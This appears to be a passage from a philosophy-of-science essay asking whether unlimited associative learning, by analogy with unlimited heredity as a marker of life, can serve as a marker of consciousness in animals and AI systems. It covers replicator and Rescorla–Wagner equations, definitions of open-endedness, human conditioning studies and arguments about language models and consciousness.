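Death limits learning mainly by limiting what can accumulate. A gene in a living bee may include changes that accumulated over billions of years, but each bee has to learn for itself which nearby flowers are worth visiting. One animal's learning can vary in open-ended ways, but it ends when the animal dies, so it cannot have the open-ended length that Birch and colleagues require of lineages. When animals learn from one another, a skill can outlast the animal that discovered it, but UAL does not require this further process of transmission.

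These differences may not be a problem for Birch and colleagues, since they claim only an analogy. But they still need a resemblance that is relevant to the marker, and selection and learning may resemble each other more deeply in their mathematics.

### Natural selection as learning

Biologists use the replicator equation to calculate how selection changes the make-up of a population. In Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, the version for separate generations is:

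xᵢ′ = xᵢ fᵢ / f̄

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is that type's fitness, f̄ is the average fitness, and xᵢ′ is the type's share in the next generation. Harper sets this beside Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

P(Hᵢ) is the probability of hypothesis i before the evidence E, P(E | Hᵢ) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The two equations have the same form. Shares of a population correspond to probabilities, fitness corresponds to how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence, and in both equations dividing by an average makes the new values add up to one.

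Suppose 20 per cent of bacteria carry a mutation and leave three offspring each, while the rest leave one. Average fitness is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the mutants' share rises to 0.6 / 1.4, or about 43 per cent. Suppose also that someone gives a hypothesis a 20 per cent chance of being true, then observes something three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule raises the hypothesis's probability to the same 43 per cent.

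Bayesian inference doesn't match the replicator equation exactly. In a population, the fitness of one type may depend on how common the others are, as it does for a parasite that needs hosts, but in ordinary Bayesian inference, how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence does not depend on how probable the others are. Harper therefore treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation, and *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) also considers the replicator equation more general.

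According to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), Börgers and Sarin, and later Sato and Crutchfield, showed that replicator equations can also describe independent agents learning by trial and error. An animal's tendency to press one of two levers then behaves like the share of a type in a population, rising as long as that lever yields more reward than average.

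This is good evidence that selection and some kinds of learning share a structure, but that structure isn't what makes heredity unlimited. Open-endedness depends on where new types come from, and both equations describe only how the shares of a fixed list of types change. If no bacterium has a mutation, its share is zero, and zero multiplied by any fitness is still zero. A hypothesis with no initial probability likewise stays at zero, whatever the evidence. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) compares Bayesian updating to natural selection without variation, which sorts the types a population already has and reduces its diversity.

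Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry go further and treat evolution as a kind of learning. In their view, selection can shape how organisms develop and therefore which variants are likely to appear later. For example, if selection has often favoured longer front and back legs together, a lineage may evolve a way of developing in which one mutation lengthens both. Similarly, a neural network that has learned which features go together can generalise to new cases. This comparison comes closer to open-endedness than the replicator equation does, because it concerns the supply of new variants. But although it shows that evolution can do something learners do, it doesn't show that an animal with UAL can do everything evolution does.

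Chrisantha Fernando and Szathmáry take the comparison with heredity more literally and propose that brains contain replicators. One group of neurons would copy a pattern of connections or activity from another, with occasional errors, and the brain would keep the copies that worked best. If this happened, learning could have lineages within a single brain, and the comparison would be much stronger. But Birch and colleagues do not require such copying for UAL, so an animal could have all five elements without it.

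### Learning by correcting errors

The best-known rule of associative learning involves neither copying nor a population of variants. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published it in 1972:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a stimulus's association with a reward, and ΔV is its change in one trial. α measures how noticeable the stimulus is, and β measures how readily the animal learns about this reward. λ is the greatest total strength the reward can support. ΣV is the combined associative strength of all the stimuli present, or how much reward the animal expects. The expression in brackets is therefore a prediction error, like the one in the 2016 network for UAL.

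Suppose a bee meets a blue light and a scent together, followed by sugar. Both stimuli start with a strength of 0, λ is 1, and αβ is 0.25 for each. The first error is 1, so each stimulus gains 0.25. Their strengths now add up to 0.5, so the next error is 0.5 and each gains 0.125. Eventually each has a strength of about 0.5, the bee fully expects the sugar, and learning stops.

Tyulmankov describes a similar rule for the perceptron, in which each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the right answer and the network's answer. In both rules, the error determines the direction of the next change. Natural selection has no equivalent. When an antibiotic kills some bacteria, their deaths do not make a useful mutation more likely in the survivors.

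Error correction can therefore be much faster than selection, but it can only adjust quantities that are already there. Suppose blue alone and lavender alone both come before sugar, but the two together never do. The Rescorla–Wagner rule needs a strength of 1 for each, so it predicts a reward of 2 for the combination instead of 0. A separate unit for "blue with lavender", with a strength of −2, corrects the prediction. The rule can learn this strength only if the unit already exists, because it can't create units.

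How open-ended an animal's learning is depends more on the parts of its brain that combine features into compounds than on the rule that adjusts the compounds' values. If those parts only combine a fixed set of features, the range of possible compounds is large but fixed. That range can grow if learning also gives the animal new features to combine.

### Measures of open-endedness

Researchers who study artificial life have tried to distinguish a large fixed space from a growing one. They want to know why evolution on Earth keeps producing novelty, while evolution in computers tends to stall. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report that a workshop in York found several kinds of open-endedness and no single test for them. The workshop's report, by Tim Taylor and colleagues, divides them into two groups:

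- Ongoing adaptive novelty: new adaptations, new kinds of entity, major transitions, and improvements in the ability to evolve.
- Ongoing growth in complexity: more complex entities, or more complex interactions between them.

UAL could satisfy the first item for a while, if a learned behaviour counts as an adaptation. It could also produce more complex behaviour, as when an animal adds links to a chain. But its definition doesn't require animals to keep producing new kinds of behaviour or to get better at learning as they learn.

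These researchers do not consider new items alone enough for open-endedness. Packard and colleagues describe a simple system by Hintze that keeps producing new entities that are statistically similar. A bee that learned one striped pattern after another, each with its stripes in a slightly different place, would be producing this kind of novelty. *TerraLingua* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a simulated society of agents run by language models. Under some conditions the agents made a larger share of highly novel artefacts, but these were less complex and did not lead to further development. The paper therefore requires persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity as well as novelty.

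*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) classifies novelties by how they relate to an observer's initial model of the system. An exploratory novelty fits the existing model. An expansive one requires a change to the model but no new concepts, and a transformational one requires a new concept. If a scientist models a bee's world with 30 features, any new combination of them is exploratory. If the bee learned to distinguish two shades of blue it had at first confused, the change would arguably be expansive, because the scientist would have to add a feature. Taylor counts a continuing supply of useful exploratory novelties as a kind of open-endedness, but Banzhaf and colleagues, whose scheme he adapts, do not. Whether UAL is open-ended could depend on which of them is right. *A Matter of Time* (2026) takes the stricter view that a system with fixed rules remains bounded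 however many paths it can follow, and that strong open-endedness requires the system to change the rules by which it reaches new states.

The philosopher Mark Bedau and Norman Packard measure open-endedness with evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long particular components persist in a population, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) explains. A continuing supply of new components that last suggests that evolution is still producing useful ones. An experimenter could treat each learned association as a component and record how long the animal keeps using it. An animal with UAL would score well while it kept adding associations that lasted, but its score would level off once each new one displaced an old one. More generally, researchers can collect statistics only on the kinds of component they specified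 in advance, so they might not detect an animal starting to learn in an entirely new way.

### Novel but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a definition that isn't restricted to evolution. A system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer sees everything up to time t and predicts what the system will produce at a later time T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the expected error of that prediction. The two conditions are then:

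- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ for which ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: if t′ is later than t but earlier than T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The first condition is that something harder to predict always lies ahead, and the second is that seeing more of the past always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, there is nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the second, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

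One can apply this to an animal in two ways. A scientist can be the observer, predicting the animal's behaviour. Or the animal can be the observer, and its surroundings are open-ended if they keep presenting it with things that are new to it but that its past learning helps it predict. The second seems closer to what Birch and colleagues mean when they say an animal with UAL can learn about the world in an open-ended way. But the result then depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its abilities, since a bee in an empty box would have nothing new to learn even if its brain were capable of learning more.

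Hughes and colleagues also allow for observers with limited time and memory. A person who reads ever harder encyclopedia articles will find them novel and learnable until their memory is full. After that, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule, so having read more articles no longer helps. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if what it produces is novel and learnable only up to some time. By this standard, UAL could be open-ended until the animal's memory filled up or the animal died.

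One of their examples has a vast number of possibilities but does not stay open-ended. AdA, an artificial agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion possible task variants, more than 20 times the number of the bee's combinations. Its new abilities started to level off after about a month because of limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of its network. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same definition and places many current AI systems on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents. Animals' learning may also be open-ended to different degrees.

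Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a learner can keep producing things that are novel and learnable without getting better at anything. They ask how much information about its environment a learner needs to earn a given average reward. They define an environment as open-ended if some learner can keep earning rewards that require more and more information, with the amount it needs growing in proportion to time.

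This excludes any fixed list of options, however long. A learner needs at most 30 bits of information to pick one option out of 2³⁰, so a bee that only had to find the best of a billion flowers would be in a closed world. An endless supply of unrelated options isn't enough either. Zhu and Van Roy prove that if the options' values are independent and come from the same distribution, the information that matters grows at most with the logarithm of time. After 3.5 million trials, that is about 22 bits.

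The open-ended example has an endless list of items, and the learner can choose any finite set of them each time. Most items do harm, but about one in six is worth including. A learner that keeps finding good items and remembers them can keep improving its choice. The theory so far covers only simple choice problems, where one choice doesn't change what is available later. But it helps explain why remembering and combining what one has learned may matter more than having many things to learn.

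The same is true of heredity, since digital organisms can stop improving even though they have a vast number of possible types. But when conditions are good, heredity can progress further than learning, because a lineage can outlive its members and its genome can grow longer, whereas an animal has only one lifetime and one brain.

### How to test it in animals

A test of open-endedness would have to follow the same animals for much longer than a test of any one element of UAL. Zhu and Van Roy's example suggests a design in which an experimenter could offer bees 20 new kinds of artificial flower a day, each with its own combination of colours, shapes and scents. One in six kinds would contain sugar and the rest something bitter, with no simple rule to separate them. Earlier kinds would remain available with the same contents. After 20 days, a bee would have met 400 kinds.

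If the bee's learning were still open-ended at that point, the bee would choose correctly among both old and new flowers, and the number of good kinds it used would still be rising. If that number levelled off after 60 kinds, the bee would have reached a limit, even though it faced a billion possible combinations.

A second experiment could test whether bees build on what they learn. One group would learn a series of problems in which each solution helped with the next, while another group would get the same amount of practice on unrelated problems. The experimenter would then teach the second group any facts it was missing and give both groups the next problem in the series. If the first group learned it faster, and its advantage grew as the series went on, its earlier learning would be helping it learn as well as adding to its memory. To look for Taylor's expansive novelty, the experimenter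 could also check whether training enabled the bees to use features they could not distinguish at the start.

Such an experiment could show only that an animal did not reach a limit in the time available, not that its learning has no limit. But experimenters could still learn something by running versions of these tests on different species, such as sea slugs, pond snails, bees and rats. If the species with all five elements of UAL kept improving long after the others had stopped, "unlimited" would describe a real difference between two kinds of learner. If the limit rose a little from each species to the next, there would be no natural point at which limited learning became unlimited, and supporters of UAL would have to defend it as a marker on the basis of its five elements alone.

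## Can the precedent support a verdict on consciousness in animals and AI?

If there is no natural boundary between limited and unlimited learning, the five elements of unlimited associative learning (UAL) have to support the case for consciousness by themselves. The comparison with life might still help them. To see where, we can write out the whole inference:

1. Unlimited heredity is a marker of life. Where it arises without help from earlier systems that have it, it requires all the hallmarks of life, and these are enough for life.
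2. Consciousness resembles life in whatever way makes such a marker possible.
3. The eight hallmarks of consciousness are enough to make a living organism conscious.
4. UAL requires all eight hallmarks, at least where it evolved and nobody built it.
5. The system in question has UAL.
6. The system is a living organism, and its UAL evolved.
7. Therefore the system is conscious.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 to 6 alone, so someone who is sure that unlimited heredity marks life still needs separate evidence for those four premises.

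| Premise | What the origin of life contributes | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited heredity marks life | This is the precedent itself | Experiments on whether long RNA can last without a living system |
| Consciousness resembles life in the relevant way | Half of the comparison | An account of why markers work that covers both |
| The hallmarks are enough for consciousness | Nothing | A good theory of consciousness, or agreement among theories |
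| UAL requires the hallmarks | A reason to look for such a connection | Studies of brains and models of learning |
| The system has UAL | Nothing | Learning experiments |
| The system is alive and its UAL evolved | Nothing | The system's history |

In *On plants and principles*, Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo criticise the proposal for a "critical oversight" in its basis in unlimited heredity. If they are right, their criticism weakens the precedent but does not affect the premises about animals.

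Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent probability to the claim that the hallmarks are enough for consciousness. Assuming that claim is true, they give 90 per cent to the claim that UAL requires the hallmarks, and assuming both are true, 90 per cent to the claim that bees have UAL. The probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent. Bees might be conscious even if one of the claims is false, so 65 per cent is a minimum for the probability that they are conscious. Facts about the origin of life can raise this minimum only if they justify raising one of the three probabilities, and it is hard to see how facts about RNA could show that attention, agency and the rest are enough for pain.

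### Checking the marker against clear cases

Biologists can check a marker of life against clear cases, much as doctors check a new test for a disease on people they already know to be ill or healthy. Bacteria and oak trees are clearly alive, and salt crystals clearly aren't. If someone found long, varied RNA multiplying on bare rock, biologists could examine it and agree that it had no boundary, even if they disagreed about whether to call it alive.

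Birch and colleagues also have clear examples of things without experience, such as cyclones, stars and volcanoes. But none of these has UAL, so they can't show whether UAL ever occurs without consciousness. Testing that would require an animal with UAL that researchers already knew to be unconscious, and nobody knows how to recognise one. Birch and colleagues therefore say that the evidence must come from humans, who can report whether they experienced a stimulus.

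Human experiments usually compare stimuli that a person notices with stimuli that the same person misses, but the question about a bee is whether it experiences anything at all. Gottlieb mentions a complication raised by Gough, that a certain kind of brain state might be conscious only in a system that has some further feature. The state might then explain why a person hears one tone and misses another, but a fly in the same kind of state might hear nothing because it lacks that feature.

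### What people learn without noticing

In a common experiment, a person hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in the eye, until the tone alone makes them blink. In trace conditioning, the tone stops before the puff arrives. Gottlieb describes a 1998 study by Clark and Squire in which only the participants who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in anticipation. Distracting participants with a film disrupted this learning. In 2000, Manns, Clark and Squire asked some participants to predict the puff and others their own blinks. Only those who predicted the puff showed trace conditioning.

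These results fit the prediction that people cannot learn in this way about a stimulus they did not consciously experience. But they might show only that such learning requires attention, since both the film and the task of predicting one's own blinks drew attention away from the link between tone and puff. Attention can apparently occur without consciousness. People with blindsight can attend to the part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, and doing so improves their performance on tasks there. Attention also seems to matter for trace conditioning in insects. This suggests that insects and people learn across gaps in time in similar ways, but it does not suggest that insects feel anything.

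Gottlieb also cites a 2012 study in which Arzi and colleagues found trace conditioning in sleeping people. This looks like a direct counterexample. A defender of UAL could reply that the sleepers had some experience and forgot it. But if people can have experiences that they never report, a missing report in studies of awake people is also weaker evidence that they had no experience.

The opposite problem is that even simple learning may require consciousness. Birch and colleagues expect simple learning to persist when people don't consciously perceive the stimulus. But Jablonka and Ginsburg cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Mertens and Engelhard, which suggests that even fear conditioning may require consciousness of the stimulus, and a 2023 study by Skora and Scott, which suggests that all instrumental learning in humans requires it.

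They see two ways to interpret this. Humans may have such strong conscious control over behaviour that consciousness is often involved even in simple learning. If so, experiments on people are a poor guide to what a bee can learn unconsciously. Alternatively, simple instrumental learning may itself be a sign of consciousness. A simpler marker than UAL would then detect more of the animals that are conscious.

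### Which theories would accept the evidence?

Gottlieb describes a 2022 study by Grover and colleagues, which found that fruit flies can learn to associate a visual signal with an event that occurs up to 20 seconds after the signal ends. He asks which theories of consciousness would treat this as evidence that the flies have experiences.

He argues that to learn across a gap, an animal must attend to the signal and hold it in working memory, where many parts of the brain can use it. He calls this global access. The question is then whether global access is evidence of consciousness. Write A for "the animal has global access to the signal" and C for "the animal is conscious of the signal". Gottlieb sets two conditions, where k is a threshold such as one half:

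P(C | A) > k

P(A and C have an explanatory connection | A and C) > k

The first condition is that consciousness is probable when there is global access. The second is that one probably helps to explain the other. Gottlieb adds the second because a claim can be highly probable given some fact without that fact being evidence for it. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but his taking them is not evidence of this because it does not help to explain it.

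| Theory | What it says about consciousness | Is global access evidence of it, according to Gottlieb? |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | A state is conscious when attention brings it into a workspace that many systems share | Yes |
| Prinz's attention theory | A state is conscious when attention makes it available to working memory | Yes, though this may be a version of the workspace theory |
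| Recurrent processing | Seeing is conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones | No, because access and experience can occur separately |
| Higher-order theories | A state is conscious when the subject is aware of being in it | Mostly no, with one plausible exception |
| Integrated information | Consciousness is integrated information | Doubtful, because consciousness has no strict function |
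| Attention schema | The brain's model of its own attention explains why people claim to be conscious | No clear support, because it explains the claim and not the experience |
| Midbrain theory | Consciousness depends on a model of the body in space, in the midbrain or an equivalent structure | No |

Some readers may find the second condition too strict. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm even though neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, whatever brain structures produce consciousness might also produce trace conditioning. Gottlieb considers a similar reply but doubts it works, partly because several theories, by design, don't specify which brain structures are involved.

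His test also condenses most of the hallmarks into global access, whereas Birch and colleagues ask whether an animal with all eight is conscious. Irvine points out that Merker, and Barron and Klein, have argued that an animal is conscious if it has a set of abilities based on representing its own body acting in space. These abilities correspond to several of the eight hallmarks. A supporter of this midbrain theory could therefore deny that global access explains experience and still accept that an animal with all eight hallmarks is conscious.

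Higher-order theorists cannot agree so easily. On one version of their view, a fly would need concepts of its own mental states and of itself to be conscious, and Gottlieb sees no evidence that insects have such concepts. He also reports that Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal, in *The Extra Ingredient*, find the hallmarks a rather disparate collection. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka defend their rejection of higher-order theories in *The learning-consciousness connection*, their reply to nine commentaries. The precedent of life does not support that rejection, because higher-order theorists can accept everything Gánti said about cells.

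### Does UAL merely restate the hallmarks?

Ginsburg and Jablonka have criticised other approaches to consciousness for offering little more than a new description of its necessary conditions. Irvine thinks UAL partly shares this fault. Trace conditioning, for example, is both part of UAL and a test for integration over time. Learning about compound stimuli likewise tests for binding, or for global broadcast if the compound combines several senses, and learning from rewards tests for an evaluative system. Saying that UAL requires these hallmarks is therefore close to saying that an animal that passes the tests has what they measure.

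But a restatement can still be true. If learning about compounds requires binding, an animal that learns about them certainly has that hallmark. The drawback is that UAL then gives us no evidence about binding that a direct test would not.

Irvine's other, more serious objection is that UAL is a poor guide to the remaining hallmarks, namely intentionality, agency and embodiment, and the distinction between self and other. Birch and colleagues describe these as representing one's own body in space and choosing actions to reach a goal. A bee in a harness can learn to put out its tongue for one scent and not for another. The bee may well have a sense of where its body is, but it has no reason to use that sense in the experiment. In their reply to the commentaries, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka answer the criticism that they underplayed spatial modelling.

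Unlimited heredity is also partly defined by the hallmarks of life it is meant to reveal. It is a capacity to form varying lineages, which by definition requires reproduction and some form of information storage. The definition does not include a boundary, metabolism, stability, regulation, growth or death, so whether heredity requires these is a question for chemistry.

Both markers are therefore most reliable in the cases where they are least informative. The difficult step for heredity is getting from copying to a cell, and for UAL it is getting from learning to a subject with a body and a point of view. Even if chemists completed the first step, psychologists would still have to complete the second separately.

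Godfrey-Smith (2021) also separates the hallmarks from the marker. In *Learning and the biology of consciousness*, he takes the hallmarks seriously but suggests that UAL may have a more limited role. It might, for instance, mark a new cognitive ability in animals that already had experiences, in which case consciousness would be older than UAL.

Irvine does not think researchers would lose much by giving up a single marker. They could test learning with conditioning experiments, and agency with experiments on how animals choose and control their actions. For bees, researchers would then have evidence about each hallmark and would not need the disputed claim that UAL requires them all. They would still need the claim that the hallmarks are enough for consciousness, which no experiment on bees can settle. Gottlieb allows that people might reasonably protect insects on much weaker evidence,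 given how many die in farming, even if that evidence would not settle the scientific question.

### Three kinds of artificial learner

In *The origin of consciousness*, Ginsburg and Jablonka use MuZero, an AI system made by DeepMind, as an example of learning without consciousness. MuZero learned to play chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari video games. Ginsburg and Jablonka describe its ability to learn as superhuman, but consider it no more conscious than a washing machine. They conclude that learning alone is not sufficient for consciousness, and that the architecture behind complex learning constitutes basic consciousness "in living organisms".

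MuZero could be a counterexample to UAL as a general marker only if it had UAL. We can compare MuZero with a language model whose weights stay fixed, and with a system that keeps updating its weights. Weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how a neural network responds. A language model with fixed weights can still learn within its context, the text it receives as input. If someone writes that a "zib" earns a point and a "wug" loses one, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation.

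| Element of UAL | Language model with fixed weights | MuZero | System that keeps updating its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound stimuli | It can use a rule about a blue zib with a stripe | It values whole arrangements of pieces | Possible |
| Novel stimuli | It can use words invented for the test | It can judge new positions, but a new game requires more training | Possible |
| Second-order conditioning | It can link B to a reward through A if the text describes both links | It learns to value positions that lead to other good positions | Possible |
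| Trace conditioning | Doubtful, because the earlier text is still in its input | Partly, because rewards come late but the board may still show earlier moves | Possible, if the signal has gone from the input |
| Flexible revaluation | Quick, if the text announces or shows the change | Slow, because it requires more training | Depends on how fast the weights change |

A language model could probably pass written versions of most of these tests, but passing may not mean much, as trace conditioning shows. In honeybee experiments, a scent may linger during the gap between the two signals. With a language model, the first signal always stays in the input, because the system feeds the whole conversation back in each time. Erik Hoel, in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, calls this a form of external memory. Given the same text and history, the model always assigns the same probabilities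 to its next words.

A fair test would remove the signal from the context before the reward appeared, leaving a model with fixed weights nothing to learn from. This is fair even though a brain also has to keep some record of the signal, because the brain forms that record itself, whereas the software around the model stores the conversation.

It is also unclear what counts as a reward for a language model. Losing a point in a conversation changes what it writes, but that doesn't show the loss is bad for it. MuZero's training does score some outcomes higher than others, though its designers chose which ones. Birch and colleagues require an evaluative system, but their definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to maximise a number that a programmer chose.

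Success in unfamiliar environments does not show which elements a system has. Hoel notes that, when he wrote, even the best language models struggled to play Pokémon without purpose-built help. That could change quickly, and a system might play well by planning, by keeping notes in its context or by changing its weights. To test for UAL, an experimenter would have to vary the signals, gaps and rewards one at a time, as researchers do with bees.

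The system that keeps updating its weights is the best candidate of the three. If it met a new combination of signals, received a reward after the signals had stopped, and later used what it had learned in a chain, it would meet the same criteria for UAL that a rat must meet, since the definition doesn't exclude systems made of silicon.

### Why the marker gives no verdict on machines

Even so, Birch and colleagues would not conclude that such a machine was conscious. They accept that it might lack the hallmarks of consciousness, and they class its UAL as derived, like the heredity of a computer virus.

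UAL in a machine shows that conscious beings have existed somewhere, but not whether the machine itself is conscious. Similarly, a print in the mud normally shows that an animal crossed a field, but if someone made the print with a carved wooden foot, it shows only that there are animals somewhere for the carver to imitate. An animal may still have crossed the field, but the carved print doesn't show whether one did.

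Ginsburg and Jablonka's confidence about MuZero must therefore come from a broader view of what consciousness requires, not from UAL. If MuZero lacks UAL, the absence of a positive marker proves nothing, and if it has UAL, the marker doesn't apply. In their reply to commentators on their 2022 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg write that learning machines are relatively easy to build but sentient machines do not exist. They also wrote a paper with Bronfman on when robots will be sentient, so they do not treat the question of sentience as meaningless for machines.

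A machine's history alone can't settle whether it is conscious either. A virus depends on a host every time it multiplies, whereas a finished robot might learn for years without its makers. Children also owe their existence to conscious beings, and nobody doubts their consciousness for that reason. The robot's consciousness depends on whether it has the features that make a bee or a child conscious, and we can't determine that by calling its learning derived.

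To conclude that a machine is conscious, someone would need to show that it has the hallmarks of consciousness and that these are enough for consciousness in machines too. UAL is of little use for the first step. It is useful in animals because learning is easier to observe than the organisation of a brain, but engineers can inspect a program directly for a shared workspace or a model of its own body. The second step depends on whether a computer can have experiences or only simulate them, and UAL doesn't help answer that question. There is a similar dispute about whether a computer can be alive or only simulate life.

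### Hoel's argument from continual learning

Hoel argues that language models with fixed weights are not conscious, and he tries to show this without relying on any particular theory of consciousness.

Hoel starts from how scientists test theories of consciousness. They compare what a theory predicts a system experiences, based on its internal workings, with what they infer from its behaviour. Suppose they replace the system with another that behaves identically but works differently inside. If the theory now predicts a different experience, the prediction no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If the theory's predictions depend only on behaviour, they can never disagree with the inference, so no experiment could refute the theory and Hoel calls it trivial.

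Hoel says that a language model could in principle be replaced by a simpler network with one hidden layer that gives nearly the same answers, or by a lookup table that lists an answer for every possible input. A theory would be refuted if it implied that the language model was conscious but the table was not, and trivial if it implied that both were. He concludes that no acceptable theory can imply that the language model is conscious.

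The table exists only mathematically. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of exactly 1,000 words, so nobody could build it. Hoel can reply that a small enough model could have a real table, but critics can still ask why identical behaviour should make an internal difference irrelevant. If experiments on people showed that experience depends on a shared workspace, it would be reasonable to conclude that a table without one feels nothing, even if it gave the same answers.

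Hoel considers testing theories only on humans and ignoring such replacements, but thinks this would make the science of consciousness too narrow. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that a testable theory of consciousness exists. Without that assumption, he has shown only that nobody can have such a theory for language models, not that they feel nothing.

He thinks humans avoid the problem because they learn continually. A fixed table always gives the same response to the same input, so it can't replace a person whose responses change with experience. He allows that other replacements might exist for systems that learn, and he doesn't claim that learning is enough for consciousness. He says that attaching a small learning module to a language model would not necessarily make the model conscious of its conversations. His argument also doesn't rule out consciousness during training,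 when the weights change.

Birch and colleagues connect consciousness with UAL, a capacity that an animal can have even while it is learning nothing new. Hoel's argument makes learning itself necessary for consciousness and requires it to continue throughout every experience. A language model with fixed weights fails Hoel's condition, but UAL doesn't settle whether it is conscious. A machine that kept learning might satisfy his condition and have UAL, but that would not show that it was conscious.

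### Indicators and mimicry

Another approach is to collect evidence from several theories at once. *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2025), which Birch co-authored, takes this approach. An indicator is a feature, drawn from a theory of consciousness, that should make people more or less confident that a system is conscious without deciding the question. The paper's recommendations, which Sanyal summarises in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026), are to combine indicators and examine how a system works, because a machine can produce the right behaviour by unfamiliar or very simple means.

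Mimicry is an especially large problem for language models. They learn from text in which people describe their pain, so they can write convincing descriptions of pain whether or not they feel any. Their training text probably also includes accounts of conditioning experiments. A model that gave the right answers in a written test of second-order conditioning might be repeating what psychologists have written about rats, whereas a bee that shows second-order conditioning has no such text to imitate.

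Sanyal built a small agent to show how easily indicator-like behaviour can arise even without such text. The agent moves around simple grids and corridors. It is based on Nicholas Humphrey's theory that sentience began when animals' responses to stimuli turned inward and formed self-sustaining loops. None of the agent's versions learns. One has no loop, another has a loop that keeps a signal going after the stimulus ends, and the most complex also has variables that represent good or bad feeling, arousal and bodily state.

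In one test, Sanyal let the agent touch a hazard for one step, then removed the hazard and held the agent in a safe place while recording the actions it planned. The version with the feeling variables planned cautious turns for about 90 steps, while the other two did so for five. In a world without rewards, the version with the feeling variables also stopped to look around about 31 times in 200 steps, compared with about once for the simplest version. An observer might think it remembered pain and was curious.

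Its code explains why. Leaving out some smaller terms, the agent chooses between actions with this score:

score = 2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.8 × salience − 0.4 × body error

Valence is the agent's measure of good and bad, salience is the strength of the sensory signal, and body error is how far its body variable is from a target. Another rule penalises moving forward when arousal is high. The agent is cautious after touching a hazard because Sanyal wrote rules that produce this behaviour. He doesn't claim that any version is conscious.

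Sanyal also switched off the loop partway through some runs. This reduced the persistence of the signal by about 28 per cent in the version with the feeling variables and 20 per cent in the version with only the loop, and had no effect on the version without a loop. He accepts that this is partly circular, since he had built the loop to make the signal persist. But the loop alone did not produce prolonged caution, which shows that a persistent signal and prolonged caution can have separate causes, even though an observer might take them for signs of one ability.

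Engineers could use the same method to test what UAL requires. They could build a robot with all five elements, then remove its ability to distinguish its own movements from outside events. Birch and colleagues could not count the robot as a counterexample to the marker, because its UAL would be derived. But by their argument, the robot should confuse its actions with outside events, as an animal would. If the robot kept learning just as well, they would need a different reason to think that a bee with UAL must be able to make the distinction.
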